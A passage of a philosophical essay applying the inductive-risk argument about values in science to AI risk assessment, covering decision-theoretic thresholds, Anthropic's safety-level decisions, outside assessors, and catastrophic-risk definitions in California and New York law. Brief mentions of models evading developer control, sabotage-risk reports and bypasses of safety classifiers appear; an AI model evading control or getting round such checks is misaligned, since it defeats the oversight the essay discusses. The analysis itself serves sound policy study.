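The American philosopher Richard Rudner gave a classic statement of the argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). ("Qua" means "as".) He thought that the usual arguments against value-free science were too weak. Critics pointed out that scientists choose their topics because of their values, and that scientists have biases like everyone else. Defenders could reply that choosing a topic comes before the research starts, and that a perfect scientist would have no biases.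 Rudner wanted to show that even a perfect scientist makes value judgments. His argument runs as follows:

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever proves a scientific hypothesis completely.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
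5. Therefore, scientists make value judgments as part of their work.

For example, people should want a great deal of evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of some poison. They can accept much less evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

Rudner thought that statisticians make the same kind of decision when they choose a significance level, and he noted that the usual levels rest on custom. Customary levels can be a bad fit for a new purpose. Researchers often design a trial to have at most a 5% chance of finding an effect that isn't there and a 20% chance of missing a real effect of the expected size, so they accept a risk of a miss four times as high as the risk of a false alarm. But a miss is presumably the worse mistake when a trial tests whether an AI model helps people make weapons.

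The philosopher Isaac Levi replied in 1960 that scientists should apply the same standards of inference whatever the practical consequences. But Douglas points out in *Values in Science* that actual standards vary with what is at stake. Particle physicists can demand very strong evidence because waiting for it harms almost nobody, while doctors may reasonably accept weaker evidence for a drug if the disease is deadly and has no other treatment. A single standard would still balance the risk of accepting a false claim against the risk of failing to accept a true one, but it would set that balance the same way in every field.

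### The cost of a false alarm and the cost of a miss

Decision theory can turn Rudner's fourth premise into a formula. Suppose an assessor has to say whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and assigns probability p to its having done so. A false alarm, declaring a crossing that hasn't happened, causes a loss F. For instance, unnecessary safeguards may block vaccine researchers' work. A miss, failing to declare a real crossing, causes a loss M, such as the harm from attacks that the safeguards would have prevented.

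If the assessor declares a crossing, the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If not, the expected cost is pM. Declaring is therefore better when

pM > (1 − p)F

Adding pF to both sides gives p(F + M) > F, so the assessor should declare the threshold crossed when

p > F/(F + M)

Correct verdicts can be expensive too, since safeguards cost money even when a model needs them. The formula allows for this if F and M measure how much worse each mistake is than the correct verdict. Jeffrey (1956) notes in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that a choice between two actions depends only on the ratio of such differences. So the assessor has to say how many false alarms would be as bad as one miss, but doesn't have to say how bad a catastrophe would be in absolute terms.

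If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm (M = 4F), the assessor should declare a crossing when its probability exceeds 1/5, or 20%. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the figure is 1/101, or about 1%. Two assessors who agree that the probability is 5% can therefore give opposite verdicts.

| | First assessor | Second assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a miss | 4F | 100F |
| Declares a crossing if the probability is above | 20% | About 1% |
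| Estimated probability | 5% | 5% |
| Expected cost of declaring | 0.95F | 0.95F |
| Expected cost of not declaring | 0.2F | 5F |
| Verdict | Not crossed | Crossed |

These assessors agree on all the test results and what the results show. Further tests could end the disagreement by moving the probability above 20% or below 1%, but between those figures the verdict depends on the assessor's values. A verdict can also reveal those values. At 5%, the two options are equally good if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so a company that estimates 5% and declares no crossing is treating a miss as less than 19 times as bad.

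F also depends on what happens after a declaration. If a company only has to write a report, a false alarm does little harm. If it has to stop developing new models, a false alarm might be as bad as a miss. The assessor should then declare a crossing only if it is more likely than not. Anthropic worried that burdensome consequences discourage developers from admitting that a model has reached a threshold. Under the formula, even an assessor with no commercial interests should demand more evidence when the consequences are burdensome.

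Who bears the harm from each error also matters. Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm for society as a whole, but the company bears all the harm from a false alarm and only a twentieth of the harm from a miss. For the company, a miss is then only five times as bad as a false alarm. If it considers only the harm to itself, it will declare a crossing when the probability of one reaches about 17%, instead of 1%.

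### Reporting probabilities instead of verdicts

Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, but he concluded that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses. He thought they should report how probable each hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do.

His main example is a batch of polio vaccine. Tests on a sample make it probable to some degree that the batch contains no active virus. That probability may be high enough for a vet who wants to vaccinate a pet monkey but too low for a doctor who wants to vaccinate a child. If a scientist simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis, that decision will be wrong for one of them, but reporting the probability lets each weigh the possible mistakes for themselves.

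This is good advice for AI testers, because people use their results for different purposes. A company may use them to decide whether to release a model to the public or only to approved biologists, while a health ministry may use them to decide whether to stockpile vaccines. Both can work from the same estimate, but no single verdict on whether the model is dangerous can suit all these decisions.

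Rudner had anticipated this proposal. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and so must have decided that the evidence for that figure was strong enough. Douglas makes the same point about estimates of uncertainty, which she thinks only push the value judgment back a level. Jeffrey replies to Rudner's argument at the end of his paper, saying that it is not a scientist's job to accept hypotheses, including hypotheses about probabilities. Douglas was apparently unaware of this reply, since she wrote that, as far as she knew, Rudner's critics had never addressed the problem.

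Jeffrey is right that having a degree of confidence differs from accepting a claim about it. A person can be fairly confident of rain without having an opinion about exactly how confident she is. But a tester who publishes an estimate still has to decide when to stop checking it, and that decision depends on how bad an error would be. Publishing a range lets readers make most of this value judgment themselves. If the tester reports that the probability lies between 2% and 10%, both assessors in the table can see that their verdicts would be the same anywhere in the range, while an assessor who thinks a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm can see that more testing would be worthwhile.

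In *Individual values and inductive risk*, Hatchwell gives a new defense of Jeffrey that draws on theories of rational belief. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that Rudner's critics were partly right, but argues that scientists who advise policy makers still can't avoid value judgments, for practical reasons including the form in which they must communicate their results.

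Jeffrey admitted that his proposal requires a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes hypotheses probable, and that it doesn't resemble ordinary science, since physics textbooks state laws without attaching probabilities to them. Many statisticians of his time thought that often no probability could be justified, and people make the same complaint about estimates of catastrophe from AI.

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad in such cases. When a miss is worse than a false alarm, applying this rule directly to the two verdicts would mean declaring every model dangerous, even one with almost no capabilities. Jeffrey objected that someone who always follows Wald's rule acts as though nature were a malevolent opponent, although he allowed that extreme caution is sometimes wise. The rule also requires value judgments, because somebody has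 to rank the outcomes.

### Value judgments before the final estimate

Jeffrey's proposal would work best if scientists could reach their estimates without making value judgments. In *Inductive risk and values in science*, Douglas (2000) argued that inductive risk also arises earlier, when scientists choose a method, record data and interpret the results.

One of Douglas's examples is a 1978 study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Researchers gave three groups of rats different doses for two years, kept a fourth group for comparison, and examined slides of the rats' livers for tumors. Over the next 14 years, three other groups of experts looked at the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. Counting the doubtful slides as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous and may cause needless regulation, while counting them as healthy may leave people exposed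 to a poison. An industry-sponsored reevaluation made dioxin look less dangerous, and she reports that it helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

AI testers face similar choices. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as having the model reason step by step and keeping the best of several attempts. The company thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models. It may well have been right, but poor prompting raises the chance of missing a dangerous capability without raising the chance of a false alarm. How much effort to put into prompting therefore depends partly on how bad a miss would be.

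Betz doubts that every such choice expresses a value. A scientist who classified doubtful slides by rolling a die wouldn't obviously be committed to any view about health or industry. He thinks Douglas's stronger argument is that leaving the choice to chance would be irresponsible. People expect drivers and doctors to consider what their mistakes might do to others, and Douglas sees no reason to exempt scientists.

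Douglas also limits the role of values. In what she calls a direct role, a value is itself a reason for a choice, as when a scientist refuses to use a method because it would make monkeys suffer. She accepts this when scientists choose projects and methods, or when people decide how to use the results. But when scientists work out what the evidence shows, she allows values only an indirect role, in judging whether the remaining uncertainty is acceptable. In terms of the formula, values may affect F and M but not p. A tester who fears biological weapons may demand more evidence before calling a model safe, but she must not count her fear as evidence that the model is dangerous.

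Kevin Elliott's *Direct and Indirect Roles for Values in Science* questions what exactly this distinction means. The distinction is also hard to enforce, because nobody can see which role a value plays in someone else's reasoning. Douglas proposes watching how scientists respond to new evidence. If a scientist's conclusion never changes, the scientist either cares enormously about one kind of mistake or is letting values replace evidence. Douglas thinks other people have grounds to reject the conclusion in both cases.

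This test works much better if scientists publish their probabilities, as Jeffrey wanted. Suppose a company's verdict stays the same after several worrying results. The verdict alone doesn't show whether the company is ignoring the evidence or sets a high bar. If its published estimate has risen from 1% to 15%, it is responding to the evidence but sets a high bar. If the estimate hasn't moved, it may be ignoring the evidence.

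Douglas's limits prevent wishful thinking, but they still allow values to largely determine the verdict. Someone who thinks a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm should declare that a model has crossed the threshold whenever the probability exceeds about 0.01%. Current tests of a capable model probably can't justify an estimate below that. This person would therefore declare a crossing for almost every capable model while still following Douglas's rules.

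### Betz's defense of hedged statements

Betz wants science to be value-free for a political reason. In a democracy, he argues, elected institutions should set collective goals, and a handful of experts shouldn't be able to set them by building their own values into their findings.

Betz agrees that scientists who assert uncertain claims outright have to decide which risks of error to accept. But he points out that they can make weaker claims instead. A toxicologist with doubtful slides can report a range of cancer rates, or say what follows if the doubtful slides count as cancer and if they don't. Unlike Jeffrey, he doesn't require scientists to give probabilities. They can say that an outcome is possible, or that they don't know.

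Betz takes as his model the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its authors. It distinguishes six levels of understanding, from a poorly known process to a full probability distribution, and recommends statements that suit each level. If scientists know only whether a quantity will rise or fall, they should say so without giving a number. Betz doesn't claim that the IPCC always follows this guidance.

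Douglas replies that even a hedged statement might be wrong, so somebody still has to decide that it is accurate enough. Betz answers that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as certain as the facts everyone takes for granted, for example that plutonium is toxic or that Africa is larger than Australia. People can rely on such facts without first weighing the consequences of being wrong.

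Betz describes this level of certainty as "beyond reasonable doubt", a phrase from criminal law, where it clearly reflects a value judgment. According to an old legal maxim, it is better that ten guilty people go free than that one innocent person suffers. If convicting an innocent person is exactly ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, then under the formula, a jury should convict when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. So Betz hasn't shown that accepting a well-established claim involves no standard of proof, but he doesn't really need to. The evidence that plutonium is toxic is strong enough to meet any standard people might seriously propose, so their values make no difference to the result.

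A bigger problem is that hedging a claim until it is certain can make it useless. "This model might help someone make a weapon" is true of almost any capable model. Somebody has to decide how much information to give up for certainty, and the right balance depends on what the audience needs to decide. Betz would say that the audience should make the remaining judgment, and that seems right when people disagree about values. *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* defends a more limited version of this view, supporting hedges where an unhedged scientific claim would depend on evaluative standards that are not widely shared. This applies to AI, where people disagree about how cautious to be.

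### What it takes to rule out a threshold

A company can hedge its claims about a model's risks, but it eventually has to decide whether to add safeguards. Anthropic faced this decision when it released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. It had clearly established that its earlier models were below its threshold for known weapons, but it couldn't establish this for Opus 4, so it applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standards as a precaution.

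Anthropic's published plans for ASL-3 included classifiers to screen requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring of past conversations, and procedures for fixing newly found bypasses. They also included measures against theft, such as requiring several people to authorize access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. These protections cost money and may block some legitimate work, but a false alarm that leads to them does much less harm than one that stops a release.

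"We can't rule it out" is the kind of hedged statement that Betz recommends, and it was well supported. But nobody can rule out anything completely (Rudner's second premise), so "rule out" has to mean roughly "show to be sufficiently unlikely". An assessor who thinks a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm can rule out a threshold crossing once its probability falls below 20%, while one who thinks a miss is 100 times as bad needs the probability to be below about 1%. A policy that requires safeguards unless the company can rule out a crossing puts the burden of proof on those claiming safety, but doesn't specify how unlikely a crossing must be.

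A company can also change this calculation by changing the safeguards. Eight days before the release, Anthropic amended the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. A less demanding standard makes unnecessary safeguards less burdensome, which is a reason to act on weaker evidence. But weaker safeguards also prevent less harm, so failing to add them when they are needed does less damage, which is a reason to wait for stronger evidence. Which effect is larger depends on the facts.

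In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the entry-level threshold for automated research. If it had, Anthropic's policy would have required the company to identify the main risks from models pursuing their own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, because it had already promised not to rely only on the subjective assessments behind such decisions.

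So Anthropic acted on the first threshold without declaring that the model had crossed it, and did something similar on the second after declaring that the model had not crossed it. This supports a remark by the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, quoted by Jeffrey, that the real decision is the choice of an action and not the acceptance of a hypothesis. When the burden of a precaution is light, a company can take it and leave the hypothesis open, but this wouldn't work for a precaution as burdensome as a pause.

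### Dung on values in alignment research

In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, Leonard Dung applies the argument to alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Dung argues that this field is more value-laden than most, for two reasons.

Deciding when the evidence is enough requires value judgments partly because of inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Alignment research is a young field without settled methods, so errors are likely, and companies and regulators may act on its results. Companies may release dangerous systems if researchers wrongly conclude that a training method makes models safe, or withhold useful ones if researchers wrongly conclude that it fails.

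The other reason is that the field makes what the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls mixed claims, which are empirical claims with at least one variable whose definition presupposes a value judgment. For example, researchers at Anthropic reported in 2022 that they had trained a model to be helpful and harmless using ratings from paid workers. They let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Dung points out that people may give low ratings to long, careful answers that would help them more. Someone who agrees could look at the same data and deny that the training had made the model as helpful as the ratings suggested.

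Betz could reply that the researchers need only say "helpful, according to these raters". Dung accepts that this may be possible but argues that researchers don't consistently do it. In the alignment experiments Dung discusses, none of the abstracts describes the assumptions as ethical or presents the conclusions as depending on them.

That is rather weak evidence, because abstracts are short and a paper can state how it measured helpfulness without calling the choice ethical. A reader who knows that the scores came from paid raters can easily separate the measurement from the value judgment. The argument from inductive risk is stronger, because a paper can describe its measurements perfectly without stating what failure rate would be too high to call the method successful.

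Dung wants researchers to state their most important value assumptions and discuss them with people outside the field. One proposal is to use citizens' panels, in which a representative group hears from experts and then deliberates. Dung doesn't want these panels to have the final word, since the public can be wrong about values too. More public funding would also help, because companies that sell AI systems do much of the leading alignment research and have a financial interest in the results.

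### Separating assessment from decision

American regulators had already tried to apply something like Jeffrey's division. In the early 1980s they were in bitter disputes over substances that might cause cancer, and critics suspected officials of adjusting the science to suit the policies they wanted. The US National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) proposed a clear distinction between risk assessment, which means estimating the danger, and risk management, which means deciding what to do about it.

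The distinction was conceptual, so it didn't require two separate agencies. According to the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993), the 1983 report also recommended that agencies publish written assessments before making regulatory decisions, have outside scientists review them, and follow uniform guidelines. These steps make it harder for an official to choose a policy first and then ask for a risk estimate that supports it.

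But the division doesn't keep values out of the assessment. Assessors still have to decide how to count doubtful tumors, or whether a chemical that harms rats at high doses also harms people at low ones. Science often can't settle such choices, which is one reason the 1983 report recommended guidelines. Guidelines that tell assessors to assume the worst when in doubt protect public health at some cost to industry. Accepting that tradeoff is a value judgment, though it may be good policy, and assessors then apply it as part of the science.

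In 1996 the council took a different approach in *Understanding Risk*, which recommended combining analysis with deliberation throughout the process and involving the people affected by a decision from the start. They would help decide which harms to study and how to deal with uncertainty, rather than only comment on a finished assessment. For example, residents near a waste site might care about miscarriages when the assessors had planned to count only cancers.

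The 1996 approach takes better account of Rudner's argument. If the standard of proof depends on how bad different mistakes would be, the people who would suffer from those mistakes should have some say in setting it. Deliberation takes time, however, and well-organized groups can dominate it. AI companies release new models every few months, so there would rarely be time to consult the public about each one. But the public could help decide in advance how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and testers could apply the answer to each new model.

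Ziosi and colleagues describe two stages of risk management that preserve the 1983 distinction, but in AI the same company often carries out both stages.

### Outside assessors who do not decide

In late 2026 the two leading American developers let outsiders do more of the assessing. Anthropic announced in October that six people from METR would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

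These arrangements address a problem Douglas raised about handing ethical judgments to outsiders. Often only the scientists doing the research know what might go wrong. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some physicists realized the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe calculated that the chance was negligible. Rudner wondered how small a chance the project's scientists had required, and whether they had ever considered the question. Few outsiders could have thought of the danger, let alone calculated its probability. Douglas concluded that overseers would need to follow research at every stage, and embedded assessors come much closer to doing so than testers who receive a finished model.

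But Douglas also thought that overseers would need authority to change the scientists' decisions, and that without it their responsibility would be "toothless". The new assessors can publish their own estimates and criticize the company's reasoning, but they don't have this authority, and the company decides whether to release the model. This is Jeffrey's division of labor, with the company in the doctor's place. The analogy is imperfect because a doctor chooses on behalf of a patient, while an AI company has a financial interest in the release and puts people at risk who never asked for its help.

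The assessors can't avoid value judgments either, because they have to decide which results deserve attention and when they have tested enough. An assessor that depends on a company for access may also worry more about an embarrassing false alarm than about missing a danger that nobody will discover for years. It therefore matters who chooses the assessors. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. This gives management less control over the choice, but the trust is still part of Anthropic's governance.

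Assessors can make their value judgments easier to check by reporting a range, as METR did when it estimated how much AI research had sped up at Anthropic. Readers can then apply their own standard of proof to the range, although they can't check whether any redacted evidence supports it.

Anthropic has compared its outside assessors to the examiners who work inside large banks. But bank examiners work for public agencies that can order a bank to change its practices. If METR's staff concluded that a model was too dangerous to release and Anthropic disagreed, the staff could publish their reasons but couldn't stop the release.

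## Replacing contested terms with technical definitions

A legislator might respond to these arguments by replacing "dangerous" with a numerical threshold. If a law covers every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, people can apply it without agreeing about danger. This reply doesn't depend on Descriptive Equivalence, because someone who stipulates a definition isn't claiming that it covers the same cases as the ordinary word.

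### Operational definitions and explication

An operational definition ties a term to a procedure. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that a concept such as length means nothing more than the operations people use to measure it. He accepted the consequence that measuring with a ruler and measuring with light involve, strictly speaking, two different concepts. On this view, it also makes no sense to ask whether a careful measurement has missed the real length. Most researchers now use operational definitions only to state how they will measure something in a particular study, and they accept that another procedure might measure it better.

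Carnap gave a more flexible account in 1950. He used "explication" to mean replacing a loose concept with an exact one for some purpose. For example, zoologists replaced the everyday concept of a fish, which had included whales, with a narrower one that let them state a greater number of general truths about the animals it covered. Carnap wanted the new concept to be exact, fruitful, similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses, and as simple as these other aims allowed. He thought an explication could be more or less satisfactory but not true or false.

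The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that replacing a term with a more exact one may change the subject. Someone who asks whether a model is dangerous learns little from the number of calculations used to train it. Carnap's supporters can answer that the new concept only has to serve the old one's purpose. But scientists mostly want concepts that help them explain and predict, whereas legislators want concepts that help them protect people at a reasonable cost. Choosing a legal definition therefore requires a value judgment, even if applying it afterward doesn't.

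### Harm figures in California's SB 53

SB 53, which became law in September 2025, has an exact-looking definition of "catastrophic risk". According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, it means a foreseeable and material risk that one of the most advanced models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things:

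- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Investigators can count the victims and estimate the damage after an incident without deciding whether it was "catastrophic". But someone has to estimate the likelihood of an incident beforehand, and the law doesn't set a probability above which the risk is too high. The terms "material", "expert-level" and "meaningful" also leave room for judgment.

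Much of the value judgment is in the definition's numbers and conditions. The definition gives a serious injury the same weight as a death. A model that contributed to a thousand deaths, each in a separate incident, would not meet it. The definition also excludes risks from the lawful activity of the federal government, however many people might die. Someone who mainly fears the concentration of power in a state would probably have written that exclusion differently.

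Another exclusion lets a developer disregard the risk from information that people can already get in similar form from a public source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data). So a company can't disregard a risk just because a rival's chatbot already provides the same information. At least for information, the legislature sided with those who think AI companies shouldn't count each other's models in the baseline for measuring risk.

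An earlier version of California's SB 53 defined "dangerous capabilities" separately. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists merging that definition into "catastrophic risk" among several changes that addressed opponents' concerns. But large developers must still set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, so each company decides which capabilities those are.

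California's threshold of 50 victims is far lower than the thousands of deaths or grave injuries in OpenAI's framework or the tens of thousands of deaths that Shevlane and colleagues had in mind. A low threshold makes sense when the burden on developers is light, and SB 53 mostly requires them to publish and report information, with a maximum civil penalty of $1 million. The drafters could therefore have agreed about how bad 50 deaths are and still chosen different numbers.

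### Computing-power thresholds

SB 53 applies only to "frontier models", meaning foundation models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer can calculate this total by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the running time. For example, 100,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations per second would reach 10²⁶ in about 29 days. The developer can therefore work out before training starts, when there is no model to test, whether the law will apply.

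Training compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. The legislature acknowledged this in its finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risks and require further legislation. One reason is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, by a factor of 2.8 a year over 2018–2024 according to Anthropic's estimate. If that rate continues, then three years after a model needs 10²⁶ operations to train, an equally capable and equally dangerous one will need about 4.6 × 10²⁴, which is far below the threshold.

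The threshold could also cover too much. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, warns that as computing improves, more models could cross the threshold, and the law could then apply to developers it was not aimed at.

The law's heaviest duties fall only on frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Legislators raised this figure from $100 million, also in response to opponents. A developer's revenue doesn't determine how safe its model is, so the figure reflects a view about which companies can fairly bear the cost.

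California's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year, and its first report is due by January 1, 2027. Its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, which invited public comments until June 1, 2026, lists what the department must consider. The list includes stakeholders' views, the thresholds in federal law and international standards, how far in advance developers can tell whether the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The last three are good qualities in a legal test, but a threshold could have all of them and still miss the dangerous models. The department can only make recommendations, whereas an earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers it covered. The required review also doesn't cover the figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

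### The two versions of New York's RAISE Act

New York changed the numbers in its RAISE Act before they took effect. According to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, lawmakers passed the act in June 2025 and the governor signed it in December, but negotiated an amendment and signed that in March 2026. The original wording is from a bill text published by the New York State Senate, and the replacement is from the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

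| | Original act | Amended act |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the harm or risk | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
| People killed or seriously injured | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Financial damage | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model | Covered if the compute cost more than $5 million | No separate rule |

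An incident that killed 70 people and did little damage to property would have fallen below the original threshold but exceeds the new one, although nobody had learned anything new about how bad such an incident would be. The amended definition of catastrophic risk is nearly identical to California's, and lawmakers presumably wanted to spare companies from working with two definitions. That is a sensible reason for choosing a number, but it is unrelated to the severity of the harm.

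The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. From 2028, a new state office must publish a yearly report that includes any changes it recommends. Unlike California's review, the report can cover any part of the act, including the harm figures.

### Anthropic's use of the plain meaning

According to a footnote in version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or a fundamental destabilization of global systems. It decided against defining the term with a number, and it addresses SB 53's definition in separate compliance documents.

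An event can meet either definition without meeting the other. A chemical attack that killed 60 people would meet California's threshold but would hardly destabilize the world. A gradual breakdown of governments might be a catastrophe in Anthropic's sense but involve no single incident of the kind SB 53 requires. So anyone who reads that a model poses no catastrophic risk has to find out which definition the writer used.

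Using a term's plain meaning makes nothing new measurable. The term still involves a value judgment, which Anthropic makes case by case. The company admits that it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that people can therefore disagree widely about what a good risk assessment is. For new kinds of weapons, its reference point is events at least as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic. This comparison is less exact than a death toll, but it includes effects that a death toll leaves out, such as closed schools.

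### Mixed claims and what to do about them

In her work on the science of wellbeing, Alexandrova calls an empirical claim "mixed" if one of its terms has a value judgment built into it, as in "Long commutes reduce wellbeing." A researcher who thinks wellbeing is pleasure will ask commuters about their moods, while one who thinks it is a life of worthwhile activity will ask what they have had to give up. The claim could be true on one definition and false on the other. The value judgment is about what the claim means, so it would remain even if the evidence were strong enough to remove any worry about inductive risk.

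The claim "open-weight models increase catastrophic risk" also mixes fact and value. California's definition of "catastrophic risk" still reflects a view of which harms matter, but people who reject that view can use the definition to investigate the claim and agree on the answer.

Alexandrova and Fabian (2022), in *Democratising Measurement*, describe three options for researchers who need to measure something with a thick name, one of which is to turn the word into a technical term. The philosopher Ernest Nagel defended this in 1961 with the example of anemia. A vet can report that an animal is anemic by an agreed definition without expressing any view about how well it is doing. Alexandrova and Fabian think this is acceptable in highly theoretical work. When the results will influence policy, they think it lets scientists avoid responsibility for how others will use the results, because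 people will go on reading the word in its ordinary sense.

Researchers can also make the value judgment themselves and defend it. Some economists argue that life satisfaction is the right measure of wellbeing because it lets people judge their lives by whatever matters to them. Alexandrova and Fabian reply that nobody asked those people whether they wanted a score from 1 to 10 to represent their wellbeing. They see some hubris in researchers settling such questions alone, and a danger of coercion if governments act on the answers. But they accept researchers making the judgment themselves when the exact definition makes no difference, for example because an effect appears under every definition.

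They prefer to make the judgment with the people it will affect, at least in research that is close to policy. On their account, people who live with a problem know what it is like, academics know the theories and the statistics, and service providers know what will work in practice.

Anthropic's use of "catastrophic risk" clearly reflects an in-house judgment. SB 53 is harder to classify. Elected legislators chose its figures, which gives those figures more legitimacy than a company's would have, but the committee's account of the late changes mostly describes efforts to satisfy opponents rather than to ask potential victims what they regard as a catastrophe.

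### The Turn2us study

Alexandrova and Fabian tested their proposal with Turn2us, a British charity that helps people in financial trouble. The charity wanted to know what "thriving" means for these people and how to tell whether its work helps them thrive. A survey of its users drew 1,550 responses. A working group then brought together equal numbers of Turn2us staff, academics and people who had experienced sudden financial insecurity. Members conducted 23 interviews with people from the groups they didn't belong to, and the academics looked for common themes. The project used grant money to pay participants the London living wage.

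The group agreed on a preliminary theory of thriving and took it to the charity's board, and then to a workshop with 12 more people who had lived with financial hardship. They mostly asked for changes to the wording. The organizers then used a second survey to seek endorsement of the final report.

The group produced a shared concept and some possible survey questions, but not yet a validated scale. It concluded that no single measure would suit all of the charity's work. Existing questionnaires had failed for practical reasons. Some were too long for a person urgently seeking money, and others barely registered the changes from the charity's help.

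This shows that people with very different backgrounds can agree on what a thick term should mean in one setting, but not that people with opposed interests, such as AI companies and their critics, can do the same. Alexandrova and Fabian accept that their method may not suit national statistics, and that special interests can use public participation to appear legitimate.

### Ohnesorge's objection

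The philosopher Miguel Ohnesorge thinks such proposals underestimate how hard it is to measure anything. In *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values* (2025), he calls something quantified only if researchers are justified in using a scale with equal intervals, as on a thermometer. Even physicists took decades or centuries to meet this standard for some quantities.

Supporters of aligning measures with people's values disagree about whether to survey people or involve them directly, and about whether to consult those a measure affects or the whole public. Values differ between groups and change over time, so in Ohnesorge's view all their proposals assume that scientists could quantify the same thing in several ways, one for each set of values. He finds no evidence for this assumption. The pilot projects, including the one with Turn2us, concern things like wellbeing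 and mental health, which nobody has yet quantified by his standard.

His counterexample comes from the study of earthquakes. Early scales measured an earthquake's intensity at a particular place. The Rossi-Forel scale had ten levels, which people recognized by signs such as seismograph readings, "general panic" or a great disaster. Citizens in earthquake regions helped design such scales and sent in reports. Maps of intensity showed where the danger was greatest, and so where to restrict building. But the steps between levels were not equal, and different signs could point to different levels for the same earthquake in the same place.

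In 1935 Charles Richter proposed measuring magnitude instead. He gave each earthquake one number based on the largest wave on a seismograph, adjusted for distance. A later scale calculated magnitude from the size of the fault, how far it slipped and how rigid the rock was. These measurements agree across instruments and regions, and scientists have used them to learn about the Earth's interior, but they were much less useful to someone deciding where to build a house. Seismologists had obtained them by excluding the public and redefining what the size of an earthquake meant. By the twenty-first century they had to revive intensity scales based on people's reports to make progress in reducing the danger from earthquakes.

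Ohnesorge generalizes from this case:

1. Scientists should align the value-laden choices in designing a quantitative measure with stakeholders' values.
2. Quantifying something requires scientists to change the definition and scope of the original concept.
3. Frequently, the new concept can't serve the values that the original one served.
4. Therefore, scientists frequently shouldn't quantify things.

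He argues that anyone who accepts the second and third premises and still wants quantification should give up the first premise rather than accept the conclusion. He agrees that measures need political legitimacy, but thinks it has to come from somewhere else, perhaps from a requirement that they serve people's long-term interests, though he leaves the details for later.

The third premise is the weak one. One history can't show how often the conflict occurs, and seismologists now use both kinds of scale, so nobody had to choose one for good. The argument also applies only to scales with equal intervals. A regulator deciding whether a model needs safeguards can manage with a few ordered levels, as builders did with intensity maps, and the public could help define those levels.

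The comparison fits compute thresholds fairly well. Training compute, like an earthquake's magnitude, is a single exact number that describes the source. How much harm a model does also depends on who uses it and how well other people have prepared, just as the damage from an earthquake also depends on the buildings.

### From concept to score in a safety benchmark

A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the concept it is said to measure. Many AI tests are benchmarks, which combine a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that a review of 445 benchmarks for language models found that more than half had a contested definition of what they measured, or no definition. Nearly half came with no argument or evidence for their construct validity.

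They also summarize a scheme from Hanna Wallach and colleagues (2025) that separates four things researchers often conflate. The table applies the scheme to a demonstration benchmark on teenagers' mental health from *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026).

| Step | What it is | In the teenage mental-health benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything that different people mean by a term | A chatbot that is safe for a teenager in distress |
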